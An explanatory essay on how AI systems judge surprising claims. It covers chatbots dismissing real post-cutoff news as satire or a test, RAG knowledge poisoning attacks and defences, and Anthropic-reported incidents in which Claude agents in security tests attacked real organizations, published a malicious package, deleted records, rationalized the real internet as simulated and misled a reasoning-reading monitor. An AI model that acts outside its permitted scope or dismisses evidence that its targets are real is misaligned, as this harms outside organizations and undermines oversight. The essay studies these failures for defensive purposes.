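In February 2026, a user posted more of these summaries. When he asked who led the Department of War, Gemini 3 Pro correctly named Pete Hegseth, but its reasoning had first treated news pages from 2026 as satire or an alternate reality. When he asked another question, the model classified the search results as simulated material in a test. He said it nearly always reached a reasonable answer in the end.

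All of these episodes, including ChatGPT's denial, are anecdotes. People published them because the answers were striking, and nobody counted how often the same models accepted recent news.

### The arithmetic of testimony

A report's strength as evidence depends on its likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the report if the claim is true divided by its probability if the claim is false. Bayes' rule then takes a simple form:

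odds after the report = odds before the report × likelihood ratio

Suppose a claim has a prior probability of 1 in 100,000, and a report of it is 1,000 times more likely if the claim is true than if it is false. The report raises the odds to about 1 to 100, so the claim is still about 99% likely to be false. A second independent report multiplies the odds by another 1,000, to about 10 to 1. A copy of the first report would exist whether or not the claim was true, so its likelihood ratio is 1 and the odds stay the same.

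| Evidence | Probability that the claim is true |
|---|---|
| No report | 0.001% |
| One report | 1% |
| One report and any number of copies | 1% |
| One report, but silence from an outlet with a 90% chance of reporting a real event | 0.1% |
| Two reports, with a 10% chance that the second outlet copies without checking | 9% |
| Two reports, with a 1% chance that the second outlet copies without checking | 48% |
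| Two independent reports | 91% |
| Three independent reports | 99.99% |

The two rows about copying assume that the second outlet would certainly report a real event. Even a small chance of copying removes most of the value of corroboration. In the sensor example, a small chance that an attacker controlled the second gauge had the same effect.

The number of headlines is therefore weak evidence about either event. The retweets of the AP message and much of the fall in prices stemmed from that one message, so they did not independently confirm it. Many of the articles about Maduro on the morning of 3 January likewise relayed the same American announcement. Republic World mentions confirmations from Venezuelan officials, which were much stronger evidence because those officials had strong reason to deny a false American claim.

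The absence of other reports can also be informative. Reporters work at the White House every day, so two explosions there should have produced other eyewitness reports within minutes. A program that waited for those reports would have sold late after a real attack, but it would have flagged the false report as suspect even without AP's denial.

The likelihood ratio depends on the claim as well as the source. Suppose a newspaper prints the wrong winning lottery number 1% of the time, and there are 10 million possible numbers. Readers should be 99% confident in the printed number even though its prior was 1 in 10 million, because a misprint could have produced any of the other numbers instead. So it is often reasonable to believe an ordinary report of a very improbable event.

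A hoaxer, by contrast, picks the claim that will cause the most alarm. Suppose AP would certainly tweet about a real explosion at the White House, and hackers post a false report of one from its account on one day in 10,000. The likelihood ratio is then 10,000, so the tweet raises a prior probability of 1 in 100,000 to only 9%, however careful AP's reporters are.

Selling could still make sense when the probability of a real attack is only 9%. If a real attack would cut share prices by 10% and selling on a false alarm costs 1%, selling pays whenever that probability exceeds about 9%. But an attacker could exploit this rule, as with the relief valve in the first section.

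### Why improbable events are normal after the cutoff

The version of ChatGPT that Wired tested had a knowledge cutoff in September 2024, according to CJR. About 460 days passed between the end of that month and the raid. If Maduro's capture had a 1 in 100,000 chance of happening on any given day, the probability that it happened during that period was about 0.46%. A report with a likelihood ratio of 1,000 would raise that probability to 82%. A user's word alone, with a ratio of 100, would raise it from 0.46% to 32%, which is far too high to justify a flat denial.

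This assumes the same ratios apply to the longer period. False reports also accumulate over 460 days, which lowers the ratios, although corrections accumulate too.

Maduro's capture was also only one of many possible shocks. If there are 1,000 unrelated events of the same rarity, the expected number in 460 days is 4.6, and the probability that none occurs is about 1%. A model's training data can't show which of them happened, but a current newspaper will probably contain several stories that look absurd judged by that data. People also tend to ask about events that did happen, so an improbable claim in a question to a chatbot is more likely to be true than one chosen at random.

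If an event would have happened after the training cutoff, its absence from the training data is not evidence against it. The data would lack the event whether or not it happened, so the likelihood ratio is 1. Perplexity's statement that credible reporting did not support the premise would have been a good argument after a thorough search for current news, but without one it was not evidence about what happened in January 2026.

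Gemini 3's assumption about the year was even weaker. Its data ended in 2024 and Google released it in November 2025, so no member of the public could have used it in 2024. Developers need time to turn a trained network into a product, and people then use it for months or years. When a model isn't given the current date, its estimate should therefore be well past its training cutoff.

Attaching dates to beliefs, as Katsuno and Mendelzon proposed, removes much of the conflict. "Maduro was president in September 2024" is still true after his capture, so ChatGPT needed to update its beliefs rather than revise them.

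### Experiments on claims from after the cutoff

A model can apply this reasoning only if it can estimate when its knowledge ends. *LLMs Don't Know What They Know* (2026) compared models' accuracy on dated facts with how often they claimed to know such facts. Llama-3.3-70B's accuracy fell to chance after the second quarter of 2021, but the model kept claiming knowledge until early 2023, seven quarters later. For GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3.2, the gap was only one quarter.

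A model can also deny having information about true events when it does have some. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) describes a model that denied having information about any events from November 2023 onward. When its instructions hinted that its cutoff was in that month, it produced information about a meeting between Joe Biden and Xi Jinping on 15 November. A developer's stated cutoff can be several months too early, so a program shouldn't treat it as exact.

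Models that lack knowledge of recent events can differ greatly in how often they refuse to answer questions about them. *LLMLagBench* (2025) asked about events that nobody could have predicted from general knowledge. For events after the point where a model's accuracy dropped, refusal rates ranged from 13% for Gemma 3-4B to 99% for Gemini 2.5-Flash. The paper attributes the difference to post-training, the stage at which developers shape how a model responds to users.

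Judging a claim that a user supplies is different from refusing to answer an open question. *RealFactBench* (2025) found that models with older training data were much worse at fact-checking claims from after 2025 than claims from before 2024. *(Fact) Check Your Bias* (2025) found that Llama 3.1, without outside evidence, answered "Not Enough Evidence" for nearly half of claims. The paper cites an earlier study in which ChatGPT 3.5 withheld a verdict on only 1% to 8% of claims.

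A model can easily reject some false claims about recent events without any recent knowledge. *A misinformation playbook sharpens judgement without breeding cynicism* (2026) used AI-generated false claims about eight events from after GPT-4o-mini's cutoff. The researchers asked the model to judge each claim and name the basis for its verdict. The model named general knowledge as its basis for 122 of the 240 false claims in the main evaluation, and said it had no reliable basis for 108. For example, a model can reject a claim that the World Economic Forum implants microchips without any news from 2024. The final set contained only 40 true claims, so a model that called everything false would have been right 86% of the time. A fair test of whether a model disbelieves too readily needs many more true claims, including strange ones.

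Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can You Make Models Believe False Facts in the Prompt?*, studied the opposite error. They placed false facts in the instructions of Qwen3-8B, a small language model, and measured how often it acted on them without mentioning where they came from. Training the model on documents about 10,000 other facts raised this rate from 9% to 86% on simple questions. The exception was facts dated after the model's training cutoff, which it absorbed less fully in every evaluation than a model trained on the individual fact did, because it attributed them to the text it had received.

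This was a shortcoming for the researchers, who wanted the model to treat the facts as its own knowledge. For a news assistant, it is close to the right behaviour, because users can check a claim if they know its source. But these facts were false, so the experiment also shows how readily a model can reason from a fabricated report.

### Improbable and impossible events

A system that rejects claims for being improbable also needs to identify which claims are impossible. People can tell improbable events from impossible ones, and *Shades of Zero* (2025) found that they even distinguish impossible events from inconceivable ones, although they rate the likelihood of both as essentially zero.

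Language models do less well when their probabilities are the only guide. *Not quite Sherlock Holmes* (Michaelov, Estacio and colleagues, 2025) compared pairs of sentences that differed in one word. One sentence described something unusual but possible, such as an explorer giving a car a parking ticket, and the other something impossible, such as the brake giving it one. In the hardest condition, the differing word was related to the topic in the impossible sentence but not in the possible one. Every model tested in that condition gave the impossible sentence the higher probability at least half of the time, and smaller models often did better than larger ones.

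Michaelov and colleagues conclude that the models may rely on familiar associations instead of knowledge of the world. But *Is This Just Fantasy?* (2025) found patterns in the models' internal activity that separated possible, improbable and impossible events better than the output probabilities did. A model may therefore represent the distinction without using it when it predicts words.

These results come from sentences about everyday events, and Michaelov and colleagues tested only models without post-training. The capture of a president and a current date in 2025 are both physically possible. The results don't explain ChatGPT's denial, but they are a reason not to use low sentence probability as a test of truth.

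### Possible causes of the denials

ChatGPT had no record of the raid because its training data were old. Marcus also blames the design of language models, which he argues lack stable world models that they can revise. But the Tow Center got a correct answer from ChatGPT two days later, too soon for OpenAI to have retrained the underlying model. CJR therefore blames inconsistent decisions about when to search. Searching takes time and computing power, so companies use an automated router to decide which questions need a search, and they don't disclose how the router works. Perplexity's spokesperson told Wired that its system had flagged the question as "likely fraud", so it used fewer resources to answer it.

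This is the best-supported explanation for the missing search. It doesn't explain why the answers were so confident without one, or why Gemini 3 doubted pages it had already found.

Training against deception may contribute. Levante-EMV suggests that developers' rules direct models to question sensitive political claims to avoid spreading hoaxes, but it gives no source. *(Fact) Check Your Bias* provides indirect support. For some controversial topics, Llama 3.1 readily wrote critical passages but refused to write supportive ones, and the paper suggests that this imbalance could bias a fact-checking system toward negative verdicts. Training a model to resist prompt injection could have a similar effect, because an attacker may invent unlikely circumstances to justify his instructions. To confirm either idea, developers would have to compare models that differ only in that training.

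A model may also deny a true event because the prompt resembles a test. In text written before the model's training cutoff, any passage set after the cutoff is a forecast, a plan or fiction. The model can therefore learn that a later date indicates an invented scenario, which is correct for all of its training data. After release, most prompts with such dates are real, so the learned rule no longer holds, which is a case of concept drift.

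Tests could strengthen the association if they also use invented future events. The blog post on Gemini 3 reports that the model could reproduce a marker string from BIG-bench, a large collection of tests for language models. Test designers include such strings so that developers can keep the tests out of training data. According to the post, Google therefore probably trained on a broad set of test material, but this doesn't show that the material caused the disbelief.

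### Stated dates, searches and the risk of credulity

The simplest remedy is to state the current date in the model's instructions. Google did this for Gemini 3, but the model treated the date as fictional. Some Claude models have likewise taken a date in 2026 as proof that a real network was staged.

Better wording may help. Ding, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Large Language Models When Not to Know*, studied the reverse problem, in which a model has to ignore what it knows about events after a given date. An explicit rule, such as "Use only information available before May 1, 2009", worked better than "Assume today is May 1, 2009", and instructions worked better before the question than after it. By analogy, a developer could put the date first, then explain that the model's data are therefore old and that it should expect surprising events and look up anything current. Ding and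 colleagues did not test whether this reduces disbelief.

Searching gives the model evidence that its training data can't contain. Search results settled Karpathy's argument with Gemini 3 and led to a correct answer in the Tow Center's case. The model should search when a user's claim about current events conflicts with what it learned in training, because a false denial does much more harm than a delay of a few seconds. *Unequal Verdicts* (2026) cites earlier work in which AI fact checks that labeled true news false reduced people's belief in it.

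But a model that believes whatever it finds is easy to deceive. *CAAFC* (2026) tested a fact-checking program that used Llama 3.3-70B to judge claims from retrieved evidence. For claims published after that model's release, the program correctly labelled 92% of the 182 false ones and 6 of the 8 true ones. Of the 18 claims it labelled true, 12 were false. With only eight true claims, the test is a poor measure of how often the program would deny real news, but it does show that a program can retrieve evidence and still believe false claims.

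A search program can reduce this risk by tracing reports to their origins and counting each origin once. It should also check whether outlets that would have noticed a real event have failed to report it. If the evidence is still weak, the answer can give the source and time of the report without endorsing or denying it. At 1:09 p.m. on the day of the AP hoax, such an answer would have cited a single tweet from AP's account and the lack of independent confirmation. A second search after 1:12 would have found AP's denial.

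## Search answers drawn from sources that contradict each other

Searching gives a language model current evidence, but the pages it finds may contradict each other. In AI search products such as ChatGPT's search mode and Google's AI Overviews, a search engine first finds the pages most relevant to the question, often about ten. The product then gives the language model the question, passages from those pages and an instruction to answer from them. Engineers call this retrieval-augmented generation.

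The model may repeat whatever the retrieved pages contain. Xiang, Wu and colleagues (2024) mention in *Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption* that Google's AI Overviews suggested putting glue on pizza because of unreliable content on a web page. When the pages disagree, the right way for the model to handle the conflict depends on why they disagree.

### Five types of search result

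*DRAGged into CONFLICTS* (Cattan, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025) sorts search results into five types and defines a suitable response to each. The examples below come from that paper.

| Type | Question and results | Expected response |
|---|---|---|
| No conflict | When did the Titanic set sail? One page gives 10 April 1912 and another only April 1912. | Give the date without hedging |
| Complementary answers | Who has the biggest airport? Saudi Arabia's King Fahd airport has the most land, and Atlanta's has the most passengers. | Combine the answers and explain when each applies |
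| Conflicting opinions or research | Is fasting good for people with diabetes? One page cites small studies with good results, and another advises against it. | Summarize both sides neutrally |
| Outdated information | How many people have visited the International Space Station? One page gives 258 as of May 2022, and another 279 as of March 2024. | Give the latest figure, with the older one as optional background |
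| Misinformation | When did season 5 of *Prison Break* come out? One page gives 4 April 2017 and another 30 May 2017. | Give 4 April and ignore the wrong page |

The annotators separated complementary answers from conflicting opinions by asking whether one person could reasonably agree with all the pages. Neither type has a counterpart in the sensor example, because a sensor measures a single true level. Outdated information corresponds to a regime change, with some pages dating from before the change point and others from after it.

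The misinformation type covers both noise and attack. The season ended on 30 May 2017, so the wrong page probably contains an honest mistake, but a deliberate lie would get the same label. The reader needs the same answer either way, but if the error was a lie, the search company should also check the source's other pages.

People can also dispute whether a disagreement is misinformation or a difference of opinion. In their instructions to the models, Cattan and colleagues illustrate misinformation with a page that names Tel Aviv instead of Jerusalem as the capital of Israel, but governments disagree about which city is the capital.

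*CONFLICTBANK*, an earlier benchmark by Su, Zhang and colleagues (2024), covers conflicts caused by misinformation, change over time and ambiguity, as when two people share a name. A language model generated the conflicting passages. When the only passage available contradicted something a model knew, all twelve models tested followed the passage more often than their own knowledge.

### The CONFLICTS benchmark

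Cattan and colleagues built the CONFLICTS benchmark from 458 questions, with an average of 9.2 Google results each. Two annotators with linguistic training labelled each question independently and settled their differences before a third expert reviewed the label. They found no conflict in 161 questions, complementary answers in 115, conflicting opinions in 115, outdated information in 62 and misinformation in 5. These proportions don't show how common each type is in ordinary searches, because the researchers took the questions from collections likely to produce conflicts.

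The researchers then had several models answer the questions and used Gemini 2.5 Flash to judge whether each answer suited the true type. Its verdicts matched human ones on 89 of 100 examples. Gemini 2.5 Flash's own answers were suitable 65.7% of the time when it had no information about the type, 75.1% when it predicted the type before answering, and 88.0% when it had the annotators' label. It predicted the type correctly 65.3% of the time.

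Most of the unsuitable answers were not factually wrong. For questions with a single correct answer, Gemini's response contained it 92.1% of the time when the model wasn't given the type and 91.7% when it was given the true type. But a response could give 4 April as the premiere date of *Prison Break* and then add that the season came out on 30 May, treating both pages as correct.

Telling the model the type of conflict helped most with conflicting opinions. When given the true type, a version of Gemini 2.5 Flash that reasons before answering gave suitable answers to 87.9% of these questions, up from 36.2%. For outdated information and misinformation combined, where the model still had to work out which pages were outdated or false, the share rose only from 74.2% to 80.3%, a difference of about four answers.

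### The 2026 replication

In an October 2026 preprint, *Do We Need an LLM to Know Why Sources Conflict?*, independent researchers Khatri, Kapoor and colleagues repeated much of this work. They mainly wanted to know whether classifiers that need less computing than language models could predict the type of conflict, but they also tested newer language models. They used 52 questions to choose settings and the other 406 for the tests.

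Gemini 3.8 Flash predicted the type correctly for 70.0% of the questions, compared with 61.3% for Gemini 2.5 Flash. The newer model's accuracy fell to 66.7% at its default setting, which uses more reasoning. Putting the same pages in a different order changed its prediction for 9.4% of questions, while repeating the test without reordering them changed it for 3.4%.

Khatri and colleagues expected publication dates to help models spot outdated pages, but removing the dates lowered Gemini 3.8 Flash's accuracy by only 0.7 points, well within chance, and had no significant effect on any of the 11 cheaper classifiers. Telling the models which pages were newest had no significant effect either. The researchers think the models recognize outdated pages from conflicting figures and from wording such as "former" or "as of", which anyone writing a web page can use.

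With only five natural cases of misinformation, the benchmark can't show how well a model recognizes it. A model that recognizes 55% of such cases would get all five right about one time in 20. Khatri and colleagues therefore made their own test from 96 questions without a conflict. For each question, they replaced the correct answer in one page with a plausible wrong one and left the other pages unchanged.

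Gemini 3.8 Flash labelled 52.1% of the altered sets misinformation, and 3.1% of the same sets before they were altered. This is much better than guessing, but most misinformation labels would still be wrong if false pages were rare. If one question in 100 had a false page, and the model mislabelled the other 99 at the same 3.1% rate, only about one misinformation label in seven would be correct. The test was also easier than a real attack, because each false page differed from the original only in a name, place, number or date, and nobody had tried to make it convincing.

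The replication casts doubt on the value of predicted types. Khatri and colleagues used Gemini 2.5 Flash to write the answers and two models to judge them.

| Share of suitable answers | No type | Predicted type | True type |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cattan and colleagues | 65.7% | 75.1% | 88.0% |
| Khatri and colleagues, judged by Gemini 2.5 Flash | 87.9% | 91.6% | 95.3% |
| Khatri and colleagues, judged by Gemini 3.8 Flash | 91.1% | 89.7% | 96.8% |

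The true type helped in every comparison. The type that Gemini 2.5 Flash predicted produced a small but significant gain according to one judge, and a slight, insignificant loss according to the other. Neither judge is very reliable. Two people rated 100 of the answers and found about 90% suitable, so a judge that approved every answer would have agreed with them about 90% of the time. The first judge agreed with them on 92% and the second on 87%. The judges also didn't see the web pages.

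### Outdated pages that displace correct answers

An outdated page can do harm even if nobody has tampered with it and the model can already answer correctly without it. In *Stale-Document Poisoning*, Ahmed, Galke Poech and Röttger (2026) collected 317 cases in which official guidance or rules had changed. The cases include medical recommendations, software instructions, platform policies and court rulings, such as the US Supreme Court's 2024 decision to overrule the *Chevron* doctrine. The researchers first checked that a model could answer a question correctly without help, then gave it one genuine but outdated document.

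GPT-5.5 abandoned its correct answer on 74 of 83 medical questions when a document contradicted it. Two older open models, Llama and Qwen, abandoned theirs 30% and 37% of the time without any instruction to trust the document, and 66% and 75% of the time when instructed to follow it. Search systems commonly give such an instruction, and they often retrieve outdated documents. *HoH* (2025) found outdated documents in more than half of the searches it tested.

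Ahmed and colleagues then tested whether models can use dates to decide if a document still applies. They changed only the date on which the model had to answer, so that the old guidance was sometimes still valid. Changing the date alone had little effect. When the prompt also stated when the guidance had stopped applying, Qwen2.5-72B switched to the current answer in all 50 cases, and Llama-3.1-70B did so in 47 or 50, depending on the format. Smaller models improved less.

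The document was true for its time, so the model only had to update, not revise. These results suggest that large models can update when given the end date, but most web pages don't include one. Ahmed and colleagues also tried ranking newer documents higher before the model saw them, which reduced the share of overturned answers by 4.6 to 10 percentage points when the dates were accurate.

### Planted pages

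An attacker can publish pages for a search system to find. Security researchers call this knowledge poisoning. The attacker doesn't need access to the model, only a page that ranks well for a chosen question and leads the model to the attacker's answer. *A Survey of Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) notes that the planted material can keep affecting answers across many questions and sessions.

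*Ranking Is Not Deciding* (Kumar and Sahaym, 2026) reports that PoisonedRAG, the best-known early attack, succeeded more than 90% of the time with five planted passages per question, and that later attacks needed only one. Some of the later attacks imitate a regime change. *ToxicRAG* (2026) describes one in which a single document calls the true answer outdated and presents the attacker's answer as current. Others add timestamps or appeals to authority. A model might use these same signs to recognize a genuine correction.

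Reported results for defences are often very good. *TRIS* (Munir, Ononto and colleagues, 2026) combined three filters, which look for unusual clusters of documents, typical features of planted text and inconsistent content. On three sets of questions, the filters reduced the attack's success rate from 67% to 3%, from 87% to 14% and from 64% to 4%. Accuracy rose from 13–33% under attack to 58–76% with the filters.

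Kumar and Sahaym argue that many such results depend on how the researchers made the planted passages. PoisonedRAG's program puts the target question, word for word, at the start of each passage. This helps the passage rank well but also makes it easy for a filter to detect. Of 21 published evaluations of defences, at least 8, including the one by Munir and colleagues, used passages containing the question. Another 5 used passages that stood out by their length or repetition. A filter can do well in these tests without detecting whether a passage is false.

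To test this, Kumar and Sahaym deleted the question from PoisonedRAG's passages and changed nothing else. The search still found 93% of them, but the researchers' rebuilt version of RAGuard, a published filter, missed 76% of the passages instead of 19%. They also found that 12 of the 21 evaluations didn't report how often the defence rejected legitimate documents at the setting it would use in practice. Without that figure, readers can't tell whether a filter distinguishes poisoned documents from legitimate ones or just rejects many of both.

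### Answering from each page separately

Another group of defences doesn't try to recognize a planted page. It limits how much any one page can influence the answer, much as a cap limits each contributor's influence on a baseline. Xiang and colleagues call their version RobustRAG. For a multiple-choice question and ten pages, it works as follows:

1. Ask the model the question ten times, each time with only one of the pages.
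2. Drop the replies in which the model found no relevant information.
3. Count the remaining replies as votes and give the answer with the most votes.

In an ordinary search, one page can contain an instruction to ignore the others. Here the model reads each page separately, so an attacker gains at most one vote per planted page. If the leading answer among the honest pages is ahead of the next by more votes than there are planted pages, the attacker can't change the result, whatever he writes.

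Free-text answers are harder to count, because "Mount Everest" and "Everest is the highest" are the same answer in different words. RobustRAG extracts keywords from each reply, counts each keyword once per reply, and has the model write a final answer from the most frequent ones. Another version builds the answer one word at a time by adding up the probabilities the model gives each possible next word after reading each page.

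In tests on short questions with two older models, one page of false statements among ten misled the ordinary system 37% to 80% of the time and RobustRAG 3% to 15% of the time. With the model Mistral-7B and no attack, RobustRAG answered 81% of multiple-choice questions correctly. For 71% of the questions, the researchers proved that its answer would stay correct whatever a single planted page contained.

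Shen, Imana and colleagues (2025), in *ReliabilityRAG*, object that counting keywords loses too much information, especially in long answers. Their program also gets a separate answer from each page, then uses a second model to find which answers contradict each other. It keeps the largest set of pages without a contradiction and writes the final answer from their full text. If two sets tie, it keeps the one with the higher-ranked pages. With perfect detection of contradictions, this removes every planted page as long as fewer than half the pages are planted. For imperfect detection, the proof only covers cases where up to a fifth of the pages are planted.

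When Kumar and Sahaym rebuilt this detection method and ran it on four collections of documents, it rejected 42% of the clean documents. It can also mistake complementary answers for contradictions, such as those on two correct pages about the biggest airport.

The two teams share three researchers but treat search rank differently. Xiang and colleagues assumed in 2024 that an attacker could manipulate rankings and timestamps, so RobustRAG ignores them. Shen and colleagues argue that search companies have spent more than two decades making high ranks hard to fake. Using rank only to break ties is a cautious compromise, because an attacker who reaches the top of the results still has to outnumber the honest pages.

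### Majority vote against the newest page

Suppose a museum has closed at six for years and ten web pages list its closing time. Then either an attacker plants pages that list five, or the museum starts closing at five and updates its own site before the other pages change. The newest page lists five in either case.

| Situation | Pages for six / five | Correct answer | Majority vote | Newest page |
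|---|---|---|---|---|
| One planted page | 9 / 1 | Six | Six | Five |
| Six planted pages | 4 / 6 | Six | Five | Five |
| Real change, one page updated | 9 / 1 | Five | Six | Five |
| Real change, six pages updated | 4 / 6 | Five | Five | Five |

An attacker who plants one of the ten pages loses the vote nine to one. With four planted pages he still loses, six to four. With five he ties, and with six he wins. Xiang and colleagues likewise found that their guarantee disappeared when an attacker controlled five of ten pages.

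The attacker often needs fewer pages than this, because many search results don't answer the question. If only three honest pages mention the closing time, four planted pages are enough to outnumber them. Disagreement among honest pages also helps the attacker. Once four of nine honest pages give the new time and five still give the old one, a single planted page with the new time makes it a tie.

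The third row has the same vote as the first, but the opposite answer is correct. A majority vote that protects users from a lone planted page therefore also suppresses a lone up-to-date page, and so does the method of Shen and colleagues. Because the nine outdated pages agree with each other, the program discards the museum's own page before the model writes its final answer, even if that page ranks first. The final answer therefore can't mention the change.

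This error can last a long time. If a tenth of the remaining outdated pages are updated each week, about 53% still have the old time after six weeks, and most are not correct until the seventh. Some pages are never updated. If the times on the nine pages all came from one guidebook, the program is also counting one report nine times, as can happen with copied news stories.

The model's own knowledge can solve only part of the problem. *RAGSentinel* (2026) describes a method called AstuteRAG, which prompts the model for what it already knows and compares the output with the pages. This can expose a planted page about a long-settled fact. After a recent change, however, the model's knowledge is probably as outdated as the nine pages, so it adds support for the wrong answer.

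Always trusting the newest page handles the case in the third row but fails in the first, where a single planted page is enough to mislead the system. A date that the page's author typed proves nothing. A search engine's record of when it first found the page is better evidence, because an attacker can't backdate it. That record can show that a page existed before an alleged change, but not that a new page is honest, since an attacker's page is also new.

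The program therefore needs evidence besides the vote and the date. The museum's own website is the obvious place to check, because the museum sets the hours and an attacker would have to break into the site to change the hours listed there. A notice on that site that the old hours ended on 30 September would also supply the kind of end date that helped the models in the study by Ahmed and colleagues, though the same notice on an unknown site would be weak evidence.

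Without such a source, the program has to consider which explanation is more common for this kind of question. Museums often change their hours, and few people gain by lying about them. If real changes produce a single page that disagrees with the rest 20 times as often as attackers do, and there are no other explanations, the page is right about 95% of the time. The odds are worse for a page that gives new bank details for a company, because an attacker has much more to gain.

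The answer can also show the disagreement. "Most pages give six, but the museum's site gave five on Monday" is useful to a visitor whichever time is right. Under the rules of Cattan and colleagues, the model should instead ignore the lone page if it is misinformation. But Gemini 3.8 Flash mislabels three questions in ten, so a program that silently discards every page it classifies as false will sometimes discard the only correct one.

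## Claude models that took the real internet for a simulation

A search program that finds conflicting pages can show the disagreement to the user, but an AI agent that works alone for hours has to act on one version. In security tests in 2026, several of Anthropic's Claude models were told in their instructions that they had no internet access, but they were connected to the real internet. The models attacked real organizations, and in their reasoning, they usually described those organizations as part of the test.

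The tests were capture-the-flag exercises built by Irregular, an outside company. In such an exercise, a model gets a fictional scenario and has to break into a target machine to retrieve a hidden piece of information, the flag. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (30 July 2026), the prompt described the environment as a simulation but set no limits on where to look for the flag. A misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular had left internet access open. The models ran without the safeguards that block hacking in Anthropic's released products, as is usual in such tests.

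Anthropic found three incidents by searching 141,006 test runs. In September, it published a longer assessment that added a fourth. A scan of about 481 million transcripts found no others as severe. The four incidents involved seven runs, each with roughly 10 to 34 hours of active work.

- Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package in PyPI, the public registry for Python software. Fifteen outside systems installed it, and the model used credentials from one of them to enter a security company's database.
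- Claude Opus 4.7 mistook a real company for a fictional target with nearly the same name. It copied user data and, in the most aggressive of its four runs, deleted records.
- An internal research model, which Anthropic has not released, lost contact with its target and broke into a neighbouring system that belonged to someone else.
- An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 accidentally made its own target unreachable. It tried to abort the task, but the abort command didn't work, and it later broke into an outsider's machine.

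### How three models read the signs

Mythos 5 reached the real internet at action 30 of 1,881. At action 81, it wrote in its reasoning that the registry's protection against automated sign-ups "smells like the REAL internet". At the next action, it wrote that publishing the package on the real registry would be a real attack and not okay, then concluded that the internet was probably simulated.

The July report gives two reasons for this conclusion. The model didn't recognize the certificate authorities, which vouch for the identity of websites, although they were genuine. It also took the systems' 2026 date as proof that someone had staged the environment.

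Neither observation is evidence of a simulation. The model was running in 2026, so real computers would certainly show that year. Simulated ones would too, unless the designers had set a fictional date. If designers leave the clock alone in nine tests out of ten, the 2026 date is about 1.1 times as likely on the real internet as in a simulation. Inferring a simulation from the date is the same mistake Gemini 3 made about 2025. A model with old training data may also fail to recognize a new certificate authority, both on the real internet and in a simulation.

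Opus 4.7 made a different mistake. In its reasoning, it correctly described the website as real but assumed the company was part of the exercise, because the exercise network could reach it and the names matched. When the researchers paused the recorded run and asked whether the company was real, the model answered yes 89% of the time. When they asked whether it had authorization, it answered yes 75% of the time. When they asked who had granted that authorization, it acknowledged every time that its actions were not permitted.

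| Model | Are the systems real? | Is the attack allowed? | How the run ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | Briefly suspected it, then called them simulated | Yes, because they were simulated | The session timed out |
| Opus 4.7 | Yes | Yes, because the company seemed part of the exercise | The company's system stopped responding |
| Internal research model | Tested the internet and called it a replica | Yes, because the neighbours seemed to be other contestants' targets | The model recognized a real company and stopped |

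The researchers tested which belief mattered for Opus 4.7 by editing what it had just seen at points in the record and restarting it from there. It acted against the company in 69% of unedited replays. Adding a registration record for a years-old business left the rate at 67%. A notice on the company's system that access was not permitted reduced it to 23%, and most of those cases were harmless reading. A note from the operator prohibiting access reduced it to zero. More evidence that the company was real couldn't have prevented the attack, because the model had already correctly concluded that it was.

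### The experiments on Mythos 5

The researchers tested whether Mythos 5 could recognize signs of the real internet by showing each tool output from the incident to a separate copy of the model, without the earlier context. The copies judged 79% of the outputs to come from real systems. During the incident, the model had clearly labelled new evidence as real in its reasoning in only three cases, about 1% of its actions. It treated 72% of the outputs as part of the simulation and did not address whether the other 27% were real.

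The two figures are not fully comparable. The researchers asked the copies directly, whereas in the original run the model addressed the question only when it came up. The copies also did not see the prompt's claim about internet access, which was a legitimate reason to expect a simulation. But the experiment still shows that Mythos 5 could recognize the evidence.

In another experiment, the researchers paused the run at many points and asked the model whether its actions might affect real systems. Around action 70, shortly after the model committed to publishing the package, it acknowledged that they might in up to 88% of answers. By action 250 the share had fallen to about 15%, and it was close to zero when the package went online. It jumped to about 40% after the program replaced the older part of the transcript with a summary, as it does when the text gets too long. An earlier summary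 had no such effect.

The answers also depended on who would supposedly read them. Mythos 5 acknowledged possible harm in 27% of answers when the question described them as a private note, compared with 13% otherwise. When it admitted some chance of harm, the researchers asked why it was continuing. In 56% of cases it withdrew the admission, and in only 7% it stopped or scaled back. In one exchange it put the chance that its target was real at 5%, then lowered this to 1–2% or less when asked why it was going ahead.

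The most important experiment tested whether stronger evidence that the internet was real or simulated would change the model's actions. The researchers restarted the model at action 58, before it had done anything harmful, and at action 67, when it was about to commit to the plan. They edited the preceding output or inserted a new one to make the internet look more real or more simulated, then let the model continue for five turns. At action 67, evidence that the internet was real raised the share of replays in which the model said in its reasoning that the target might be real from about 11% to 88%, but the model still acted outside its permitted environment in about 45% of replays. At action 58, it did so in 74% to 89% of replays, whatever the evidence.

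Only an unambiguous statement kept Mythos 5 from publishing the package by the original route. When the output included a statement that the address was a live machine on the public internet and not a replica, the model never used that route, although in 22% of these replays it looked for a simulated way to publish the package. It had no rule for stopping when it was in doubt about whether the target was real.

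### The momentum effect

The researchers also inserted a reminder that only the systems and accounts named in the task were in scope. Mythos 5 stopped in 90% of replays when the reminder was the last thing in the text. It stopped in 55% when one turn of its own activity followed the reminder, 45% when two turns did and 40% when three did. Without a reminder, it never stopped.

Anthropic calls this a "momentum effect" and saw the same pattern in the incidents with Opus 4.7 and the internal model. It suspects that the effect also contributed to the biased reading of evidence. Over a long run, the model's own statements that the internet is simulated accumulate in its context. They all repeat one early guess, so they add no new evidence, but they may still influence what the model does next.

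The same statements misled a second model, a monitor that Anthropic tested for detecting reckless behaviour in transcripts. It flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions when it could read the reasoning that described the environment as simulated, and about 50% when the reasoning was removed. A monitor that relies on an agent's account of its situation is not an independent channel. But reasoning helped in the case of the internal research model, where the monitor would probably have missed the incident if the model's reasoning hadn't mentioned the harm.

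Tools that translate a model's internal activity into words gave some hints of unstated doubt. In 44 of the 234 actions where Mythos 5's reasoning described the environment as simulated, the translation described it as real. Anthropic considers this inconclusive because the translations can contain fabricated details.

### How the internal model tested the internet

After 24 hours, the evaluation program automatically shut down the internal research model's target. The model looked for the target elsewhere, found the public internet and reasoned for roughly 50,000 tokens about whether this internet was real, running tests as it went. It concluded that it was inside a sealed replica of the entire internet.

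Some of the model's observations pointed to a real internet. The fingerprint (a short code that identifies a certificate) of the certificate authority on the machine's trusted list matched the published one. Other observations seemed to point to a simulation. A well-known public storage location was missing, and one reply arrived in 0.155 seconds, which the model considered far too fast for a real connection through a relay.

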